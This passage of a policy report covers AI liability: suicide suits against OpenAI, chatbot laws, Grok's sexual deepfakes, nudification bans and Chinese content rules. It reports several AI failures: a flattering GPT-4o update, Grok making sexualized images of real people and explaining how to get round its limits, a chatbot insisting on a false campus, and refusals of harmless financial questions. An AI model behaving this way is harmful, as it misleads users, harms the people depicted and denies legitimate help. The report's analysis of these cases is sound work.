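Lawsuits did not prompt all these changes. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update four months before the Raines sued, after users had publicly mocked it. Nineteen days before the suit, it released GPT-5, and commercial competition explains a new flagship model better than a lawsuit. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so OpenAI gave up little by retiring it.

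The parental controls look more like a response to a lawsuit, since OpenAI announced them within a week of the Raines' suit and launched them the same month. But that month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and Garcia (2025) and Adam's father testified before the Senate. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors on October 29, 2025, about two weeks after California passed a chatbot law and one day after senators proposed banning companion chatbots for minors.

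The dates can therefore rule out some explanations but can't distinguish among the rest. Internal documents might show whether lawyers or engineers asked for a change. The *Garcia* settlement ended one chance to see such documents at trial, and the San Francisco cases may provide another.

### How a safer model becomes evidence

In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design defect must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version the company could have built at the time, at an acceptable cost and without making the product much less useful. The law is more favorable to plaintiffs in California, where most of the OpenAI cases are. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury still considers whether a safer design was feasible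 and what it would have cost.

The simplest alternative design the Raines could propose is software that responds to a high-confidence alert by ending the conversation or involving a person. OpenAI could reply that ending the conversation may leave a suicidal user more alone, and that a low threshold would interrupt novelists and people worried about a friend. The jury would have to weigh these drawbacks, but it could understand the proposed design without studying how the model works.

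Training is harder to explain but easy to test, because a developer usually keeps older and experimental versions of a model. An expert can run the same conversation through two versions many times and count the dangerous answers, whereas engineers who want to know if a different fuel tank would have saved a driver have to build the tank and crash the car. The company's records would show what a safer version cost and why the company did not release it sooner. A court could not easily write "train the model well" into a safe harbor, but it can compare two actual models after an injury.

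If a retrained model avoids 52% of GPT-4o's undesired answers, it would have had roughly a 52% chance of avoiding any particular one. That barely meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not, and the 39% figure for psychosis does not meet it. The average may understate the effect over months of conversation, because a better answer early on could change the conversation that follows. Replaying only the final message is misleading because the older model helped write the conversation before it.

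California's bar on using later repairs as evidence is also narrower than the federal one, because the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to strict liability claims. The Raines may therefore be able to use the October 2025 retraining to show that a safer ChatGPT was feasible. In the federal case over Soelberg's death, Rule 407 generally excludes such evidence unless the company disputes feasibility. The *Ault* court doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a product dangerous and risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence of one improvement from a jury. That reasoning seems right for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

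If OpenAI successfully argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the families can still claim negligence, and a safer model would still be relevant to what reasonable care required. But they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and they would lose the favorable burden of proof and much of the value of the later fixes as evidence.

### State chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing social relationship. The operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation or self-harm and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. It must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. For users it knows are minors, it must issue a break reminder every three hours and take reasonable measures against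 sexually explicit images.

The statute doesn't specify how a company must prevent harmful content, so a company could meet that requirement by retraining its model. But the crisis referrals, reminders and published protocol work outside the model, and outsiders can easily check them. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, a crisis referral and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human.

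A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Compliance does not give a company immunity, because the statute adds to its other legal duties rather than replacing them. The provisions for minors also discourage companies from finding out users' ages, since they apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. A company that installs age prediction may gain that knowledge and become subject to those provisions.

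On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. A company could hardly have met that standard with a pop-up, and no training method can guarantee that a chatbot will meet it. The governor feared that the bill would amount to a ban for minors. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that states have continued to write chatbot laws and that technology companies have tried to exempt some of their main products.

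### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU has settled by statute whether software is a product, a question OpenAI is contesting in San Francisco. Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and national legislatures had until that date to write it into their laws. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognized psychological harm.

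The directive goes further than most American law in letting courts review training. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense.

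A developer remains responsible after release for defects that arise from its updates, or from its failure to supply a safety update, while the product is under its control. How the rules apply to a chatbot launched before December 2026 and retrained later will probably be disputed.

European courts may also have to draw a line like Conway's. The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot maker could compare a harmful answer to that advice. A claimant would reply that the software generated the answer for one user, and that the defect is in how the software was trained to respond.

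A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence by letting courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output in some cases, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over AI in Europe therefore still depend on each country's law.

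## Sexual deepfakes: the 48-hour removal duty and image generators

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of a real person naked or in a sexual act. It usually harms someone who never used the software, whereas the suicide lawsuits blame a chatbot for harming its own user. Much of the harm comes from other people seeing the image, so the main American law on the subject, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, deals with publishing and removing such images.

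### What the Act requires

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the law makes two main changes. It criminalizes publishing, or threatening to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, and it gives platforms new duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 119-82* says the crimes cover realistic computer-generated images as well as real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. The Act does not criminalize generating a fake image of an adult and keeping it private.

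A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on a social network can send the platform a signed request that identifies the image, states that she did not consent to it and gives her contact details. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. It can find these copies with fingerprint matching, which YouTube uses for copyright.

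The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026. Victims cannot sue platforms under the Act, so enforcement depends on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Inside Privacy reports that the FTC has sent companies warning letters. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the agency asks victims to report any platform that has not acted after 48 hours.

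The Act also contains a small safe harbor. As PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §223a* explains, a platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful. This protection does not cover a platform that examines a request and wrongly rejects it. Unlike a copyright owner, the person complaining does not have to swear an oath, and the person who posted the image has no right to a counter-notice. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) warns that the law "spells trouble" for any service that hosts other people's content. Over-blocking is likely, since a platform loses almost nothing by removing an image. But wrongly removing a picture usually does less damage than leaving a deepfake up, so the case for a one-sided rule is stronger here than in copyright.

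The duty applies to services that provide a forum for what users post, which probably excludes an image generator that sends its pictures only to the person who asked for them. If that person posts a picture on a social network, the network has to remove it, but the generator can make a slightly different one a minute later. The new picture is not an identical copy, so the victim has to find and report it separately.

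### Grok on X

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a good test of this rule because the same corporate group owned both the generator and the platform, X. In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode. That month fifteen groups called for an investigation, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). At the time, the tool was in a separate app and had some barriers to using real people's photographs.

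In December 2025, xAI opened image generation on X to all users, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to remove the person's clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly. A plaintiff from Ohio posted a photograph on January 1, 2026, and says Grok published at least six altered versions over the next two days.

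Three estimates of the scale circulated widely. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites a one-day count of sexually suggestive images. The North Carolina Department of Justice cites a New York Times analysis of nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, judged a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result to everything Grok had posted over eleven days. (The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the period as eight days.)

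| Estimate | Basis | Sexualized images per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-day count | Images identified as sexually suggestive over 24 hours | 6,700 |
| New York Times | At least 41% of 4.4 million images, counting only those of women | About 8,400 |
| CCDH | About 65% of 4.6 million images, counting women, men and children | About 11,400 |

The estimates are fairly close, given that each used a different definition. CCDH, for example, counted people in swimwear or underwear and did not know how many had consented. Its figure of 23,000 images of children is less precise than its total of 3 million because it is based on only about 100 sampled images. Sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

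The removal duty was not yet in force in January, and it would have covered only some of these images. The Act applies to images of nudity or sexual conduct, so it generally doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, even if she finds it humiliating.

For the rest, the duty could have given xAI's owners an indirect reason to restrict the generator. Suppose victims had sent X valid requests about 30,000 images, or 1% of CCDH's total, and X had missed the deadline for one in twenty. At the maximum penalty for each, it would have owed about $80 million. Blocking the images before Grok posted them would have been much cheaper. But this incentive exists only when one company owns both the generator and the platform. If Grok's users had posted their images on another company's platform, that company would have faced the penalties.

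### What xAI restricted, and in what order

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Place of control |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | X warns that it will punish users who prompt Grok for illegal content | Post-hoc remediation, aimed at users |
| January 8 | Only paying users can generate images through Grok on X | Limit on access |
| January 14 | X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing | Output filter |
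| July | xAI sues a user for the first time over images made with Grok | Post-hoc remediation, aimed at users |

The paywall reduced the number of people who could make such images and made those users easier to identify, but it did not affect what Grok would draw. The filter announced on January 14 was the first measure on this list to change that. The North Carolina Department of Justice said that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images.

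The filter had large gaps at first. Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves or colleagues and asked for sexualized versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. It generated these images privately, whereas X's announcement had concerned Grok's public account.

xAI has not announced any retraining to remove Grok's ability to draw nudity, and doing so would conflict with its product. On January 14, in a post reproduced by Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, Musk wrote that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" when users enable adult content. Software that checks only for nudity can't enforce that policy. It also has to work out whether the person exists, which is easier when a user supplies a photograph than when a user describes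 a celebrity without naming her.

Government pressure is a better explanation for the January restrictions than the removal duty, which began four months later. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation two days before X announced the filter. California announced its own investigation the same week, and its Attorney General sent xAI a cease and desist letter on January 16 (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

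On January 23, 35 attorneys general sent xAI a letter. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* lists their demands. Grok should no longer be able to create sexual deepfakes, which would take retraining, a filter or both. xAI should also remove the existing images and act against the users who made them, and it should let all X users decide whether Grok may edit what they post. Meeting this last demand would not require judging whether a picture is sexual, so it would be the easiest to do reliably, but it would not protect people whose pictures are uploaded by someone else.

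### Who is responsible for the image?

xAI's position is that its users are. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported that the company had taken a man in South Carolina to court, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, while other plaintiffs were arguing that xAI itself was responsible. Both could be right, since a user can break the law with a tool that was also carelessly designed.

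Rulings in the private suits have so far mainly concerned where the cases will be heard. A federal judge in California declined to pause a proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A New York judge refused to delay the transfer of another case to Texas, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reported. A later complaint alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive outputs as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, xAI would have to keep such images out of the next model's training data as well as filter them from users.

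On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued companies including SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, much as New Mexico did in its case against Meta. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, which puts more pressure on the companies to change its design. Popular AI notes that the wording of any injunction would determine how freely engineers could choose a fix. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately evaded the safeguards and that the company had since tightened them. The states allege that Grok can still produce sexual deepfakes and generates advice on how to get around its limits.

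The complaint also concerns removal. According to The Record, almost 30% of the images of children that CCDH found were still on X a week or more after someone flagged them, and many stayed accessible at separate addresses after X removed them. So even a company that controlled both the generator and the platform did not reliably remove such images.

### Bans on nudification tools

Some lawmakers have also regulated image generators themselves. Minnesota's ban, which took effect on August 1, 2026, prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation. If users made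 a million attempts and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, the remaining thousand images could cost the developer $500 million. To avoid that risk, a developer might block all edits to photographs of people.

xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts protected speech. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though unsympathetic to nudification apps, agreed that the law was not narrowly tailored. A trial judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. On October 2 a federal appeals court put it on hold while the case continues.

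Since June 29, 2026, section 99 of the United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the company supplied the tool for that use. An app advertised as a way to undress people clearly qualifies, but a general image editor may not. A developer can also avoid conviction by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent.

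That defense works like a conditional safe harbor for developers who take preventive steps, but it has no list of approved controls. A developer that relied on a filter might have to explain why it had not also changed the training data, if doing so was reasonable. For hosts, the same section rewards takedown. A website that stores a nudification tool uploaded by a user commits no offense if it did not know what the tool was and removes it promptly after finding out.

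The UK has a removal duty like the American one. UKTN (2026) reports that platforms must remove nonconsensual intimate images and copies of them within 48 hours, and that the government can create a shared list so that platforms recognize the images at once.

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to add a ban on nudification systems to the EU's AI Act. Its version exempted systems with effective safeguards against such use, which would give developers much the same incentive as the British defense does. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, regulates Grok mainly through the platform that contains it.

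### Why testing needs legal protection

Developers would ordinarily test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material by prompting it to do so. If it does, the tester has created an illegal image. British law makes it a crime to make or possess such images even if software generated them, and good intentions are not a general defense. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) reports that developers therefore could not do this testing. American developers face a similar problem because federal law has no general exception for such testing.

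Developers can test indirectly by checking separately whether a model generates adult nudity and whether it generates children in ordinary scenes. A model that does both may be able to combine them, but the developer can't measure how often it would or whether a safeguard stops it.

The UK's 2026 act allows a more direct test. Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* reports that the amendment lets "authorised testers" from technology companies and child protection charities examine models before release. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says a minister can permit organizations, for purposes such as testing, to possess models built to make abuse images. The provision protects only organizations with that permission.

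This safe harbor protects testing, which makes better training possible, but it does not address liability for the finished product. A developer still has no duty to test, and a plaintiff could use a bad test result against it. But the provision removes the risk of prosecution, which deters testing much more than the risk of creating an embarrassing document.

### Filtering images or cleaning the training data

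Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download, offers some evidence on both approaches. Its 2022 release came with a filter that compared each finished image with a list of sexual concepts and blacked out close matches. Users could disable the filter with a small change to the code.

For version 2.0, released that November, Stability AI removed most adult images from the training data. Users complained that the new model drew people badly, and two weeks later the company released version 2.1, for which it had filtered the data less strictly. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), found that version 2.0 could still generate some nudity. Filtering the data had made the model less able to generate nudity, but it had also made some lawful pictures worse.

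Removing only child sexual abuse images from training data is clearly necessary, but it may not prevent a model from generating new ones. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Deleting them spares the victims further use of those images. A model trained on the remaining data could still combine what it learned about children with what it learned from adult pornography. The child-safety group Thorn therefore advises developers to keep images of children separate from adult sexual content in training data.

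Neither kind of data cleaning would have prevented many of the pictures Grok made, because a model can learn what a bikini looks like from ordinary beach photographs. A filter, by contrast, can block the combination of a stranger's photograph and a request for less clothing, while still allowing a swimwear shop to generate an advertisement.

For downloadable models, cleaner training data has the advantage because, unlike a filter, it affects every copy. But offenders can still train a downloaded model on new material. The UK government reports in a factsheet that they already do this with abuse imagery and pictures of particular children, and that the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models made to depict 128 named victims. The government also says that the new offense of making or supplying such models is aimed at the people who adapt them and will not criminalize the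 original developers.

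## China's generative AI rules: a legal duty to retrain

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require cleaner training data, filters and model repairs. Lawmakers elsewhere who are worried about deepfakes have mostly let developers choose among the three. The measures took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

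Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content", so a chatbot company can't present itself to regulators as a mere intermediary. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through "measures such as model optimization training", and report to the authorities. Optimization training means further training an existing model, for example by fine-tuning it.

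Strictly, Article 14 creates a duty to correct, and it names retraining as an example. If a chatbot keeps inventing a criminal record for a real teacher, blocking the teacher's name would stop the answer, but the provider would still have to correct the underlying problem. Because the article introduces retraining with "such as", a provider could argue that a new system prompt or a better search tool is also a correction.

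The Chinese central government's April 2023 draft of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* was stricter than the final version. When a provider found offending content or users reported it, the provider had to filter it and, within three months, prevent the model from generating it again through methods such as optimization training. The draft also required generated content to be "true and accurate", whereas the final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. Dropping the three-month deadline was sensible in one respect, since no training method can guarantee that a model will never repeat an error, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge when a provider is late.

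One economic argument for such a duty is that retraining can cost a company more than it gains, even when society would benefit, as Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, a critique of the EU's AI Act. They want liability to make companies learn what went into their systems and how to retrain them after a breach. China relies more on regulators. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. A company that fixes the problem when told to may therefore pay no fine, much as under the rights to cure in Texas and Colorado.

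### Turning the duty into tests

A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out what to test in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard with the same core numbers, whose full title begins *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard, which took effect on November 1, 2025.

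| What the provider checks | Requirement | Place of control |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content, before and after collection | Training |
| The training data as a whole | At least 96% acceptable among 4,000 or more items checked by hand, and 98% in a 10% sample checked by software | Training |
| The model's unprocessed answers | At least 90% acceptable, on 1,000 or more questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | Training |
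| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused, on 300 or more from a bank of at least 500 | Training, possibly with a filter |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At most 5% refused, on 300 or more from a bank of at least 500 | A limit on over-blocking |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | Data cleaning and filters |
| Problems found while the service is running | Prompt handling, then fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Post-hoc remediation |

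The 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass rate are in the main text of the 2025 standard. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods.

The 90% test is unusual because it applies to the model's output before other software processes it, so a provider can't pass by adding a filter. That makes it a reasonably simple way to check training. Its weakness is that the provider builds the question bank and, under the 2024 document, may also run the assessment itself. A company that trains its model on similar questions will score well, but the score won't show much about how the model handles questions nobody anticipated.

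None of the thresholds requires near-perfect results. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, so the provider still needs filters. In a training set of a billion documents, the permitted 2% would be 20 million documents.

Like other rules that depend on knowledge, Article 14 might encourage providers not to look for illegal content, because it applies once they discover it. The standard also reduces this problem by requiring regular testing, a complaint channel and enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, so a provider that doesn't look fails to comply.

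Under the 2024 document, companies that rent someone else's foundation model must use only one that its developer has filed with the authorities, which puts the pressure on the developer. For models that run on a user's own device, the 2025 standard requires a keyword filter on the device, updated whenever the device connects to the network.

The tests also show what the authorities care about most. The standard lists 31 risks, but the keyword list must cover only 17. Eight come under "socialist core values", which covers subversion, separatism and harm to the national image as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The other nine concern discrimination. Each of the 17 needs at least 50 test questions, while defamation, invasion of privacy and danger to someone's health need only 20 each.

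The 5% ceiling on wrongful refusals is the only numerical limit on over-blocking in the laws examined so far. It covers questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", but a chatbot can meet it by reciting the official account. The ceiling therefore helps a student who wants an answer about Chinese history much more than one who wants an accurate answer about a censored event.

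### The Ultraman cases

Courts have used the Measures to decide how much care a provider owes. The first such case concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero popular in China. A website, called Tab in the published judgment, used an outside company's model to generate pictures of him for paying members. When the Chinese licensee sued, Tab blocked the word "Ultraman". Foerg (2024) reports in *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* that, at trial, prompts with related words such as "Tiga", the name of a character in the series, still produced similar pictures.

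The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against Tab in February 2024. It rejected the argument that only the outside company was a provider, and it ordered Tab to stop generating substantially similar pictures in response to any Ultraman-related prompt. KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* explains that the court refused to order Tab to delete Ultraman from the training data because Tab had not trained the model. Tab had to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 the licensee sought.

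In practice, Tab would need a better filter to comply with the order. Software that compares finished pictures with Ultraman would not need the name of every character, as a blocklist would. The court also faulted Tab for having no complaint channel, no copyright warning to users and no labels on its pictures, though none of these measures would have stopped the model from drawing Ultraman. The court said it did not want to overburden a young industry, and the small award is consistent with that.

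A second case, in Hangzhou, involved a platform where users shared LoRA models. A LoRA is a small file of extra weights that adapts an image generator to one subject, in this case Ultraman. The platform claimed a safe harbor, arguing that it only hosted what users uploaded. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected this in September 2024, and an appeals court upheld the ruling that December. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the reasons were that the platform had promoted Ultraman models on its homepage and earned money from members, and that a LoRA reproduces a character far more reliably than an ordinary prompt does.

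The court ordered the platform to pay 30,000 yuan and delete the infringing images and LoRA models. Takedown can rarely remove something a model has learned, but it could here because a LoRA is a separate file that a host can find and delete. The platform had started blocking some content after the licensee sued, and the court treated this as proof that it could have done so earlier. American evidence rules are generally meant to prevent courts from using later fixes this way. On appeal, though, the same measures helped the platform defeat a separate unfair competition claim.

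Platforms can also avoid liability. In November 2025, a Shanghai court held a user liable for infringing pictures of Medusa, a character from a Chinese fantasy series, but cleared the platform because it had a complaint mechanism and copyright terms in its user agreement. In *Intellectual Property 2026*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude from these cases that platforms have no general duty to review prompts or training data in advance. For a company in the platform's position, a complaint mechanism and copyright terms are a much less expensive defense than retraining.

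A tool's purpose also matters. eHangzhou's *China’s first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports that two companies had to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for offering an AI tool designed to write recommendation posts for the platform. The court found that the companies had not taken reasonable care in how the tool worked or what it was for.

### The campus that did not exist

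In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that the campus was real and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, it replied that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

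The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed, Sixth Tone reported in January 2026. It held that a chatbot cannot make a binding promise, for itself or for the company. It also classified generative AI as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. The EU classifies software as a product. OpenAI is still arguing in San Francisco for the same classification the Chinese court adopted.

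In the Chinese legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao explains that under the court's ruling, a provider is at fault whenever its chatbot generates content that the law prohibits, but only has to make a reasonable effort to ensure accuracy. The company did so by displaying prominent warnings and using retrieval. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) adds that the court counted the company's completed security filing in its favor.

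The filing is the closest thing to a safe harbor in these cases. It did not make the company immune, but it helped show that the company had taken care, which is another reason to pass the tests. Warnings also helped, as they did for OpenAI in Georgia.

Liang's case was weak anyway because he could not show any loss, and his claim was purely financial. A false accusation of a crime would damage a person's reputation, which Chinese law protects more strongly than purely financial interests, so a victim like the teacher might have a stronger case. The court said that chatbots for health care, counseling or emotional companionship must meet higher standards, but it did not have to apply them here.

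### Where Chinese models enforce the rules

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies meet the standard, because the companies' assessment reports go to the authorities. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 text, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. No public figures seem to exist on how often providers have retrained models under Article 14. Researchers have instead measured how Chinese models handle political questions, where the rules work as censorship.

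A user usually can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model's weights or from a filter, but sending the same question to the same model by two routes can reveal which. Spörer (2026) did this almost by accident in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, while testing how well models read companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 20 questions as "high risk" through Moonshot's own interface but answered all 20 through an intermediary service. The weights evidently allowed the answers, so a filter on Moonshot's interface almost certainly caused the refusals.

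Across eight Chinese models, Spörer recorded only 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%. The refused questions were about matters such as revenue and cash flow. Eight concerned a liquor company, Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions the Hong Kong protests. Six concerned Nintendo, and there was no apparent reason for refusing them. This is the kind of over-blocking a crude filter produces.

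The other way is to download the weights and run them without the company's filters. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that DeepSeek's R1 model still avoided political topics when run locally, so part of the control must come from training. They collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and three other models did not treat as unsafe. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. To the rest it gave stock answers favorable to the Chinese government. (These are shares of prompts chosen because R1 censored them, so they don't measure how often it does so in ordinary use.)

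DeepSeek censors answers through both training and filtering. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on the company's servers monitor conversations in its official app and can interrupt or overwrite an answer. Several groups have since edited the downloadable weights to remove much of the censorship added in training.

Testing a model's unprocessed answers could spread Chinese content rules abroad, because it pushes developers to put restrictions in the model's weights, and many Chinese developers publish their weights. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten American, Chinese and open-weight models and cautions that this kind of comparison can't prove regulation causes the differences between them. Models from different countries also differ in their training data and their developers' own choices.

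Refusals may be giving way to slanted answers. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
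| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 each | 5.00 |

Sixteen questions is a very small sample. When Frank raised the number of questions from 8 to 32 in a wider comparison, the apparent gap between how often an earlier Kimi model censored Chinese topics and similar Western ones shrank from 88 points to 9. Still, one would expect this pattern from a standard that limits refusals on political subjects and also prohibits unapproved answers. A regulator who counted only refusals would conclude that the newest Qwen models had become more open.

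## Proposed safe harbors for AI developers: what each would require

The main American safe harbor proposals would protect a developer from some lawsuits if it met conditions ranging from publishing documents to passing an outside inspection. Other bills would make developers easier to sue. China, by contrast, orders developers to correct their models.

### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

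Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in June 2025. The bill would protect developers from civil liability for errors their products make when licensed professionals use those products to serve clients (U.S. Senate, 2025).

Suppose a doctor asks an AI tool for a dose, the tool gives ten times the right amount, and the patient is injured. The patient could sue the doctor for malpractice but not the developer. The reasoning is that the doctor has a license, owes the patient a duty of care and can check the answer. But she can check it properly only if she knows the tool's weaknesses, so the developer must provide three things:

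- a model card;
- a model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including its system prompt, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to human raters;
- clear documentation for professionals of the tool's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.

The developer may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they have nothing to do with safety, and it must justify each redaction.

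The bill defines an error to include a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so the immunity covers ordinary carelessness. A developer loses the immunity through recklessness or willful misconduct. It can also lose the immunity by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, but only if the missing update causes a later injury.

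If the developer discovers that its tool miscalculates doses for patients with kidney disease, it can add a warning within 30 days and leave the model unchanged, although leaving a very dangerous fault in place might count as reckless. The bill therefore rewards disclosure and relies on the doctor to catch the mistakes. A developer that tests less will find fewer failures to disclose, but its model card must be at least as rigorous as its competitors'. Publishing the raters' guidance would at least open an important part of training to outside criticism, which few other rules do.

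The immunity would not have protected OpenAI from the Raines' lawsuit or Google from Starbuck's, because neither case involved a professional serving a client. Congress did not pass the bill before December 1, 2025, when it was proposed to take effect.

### Illinois: a shield for catastrophes

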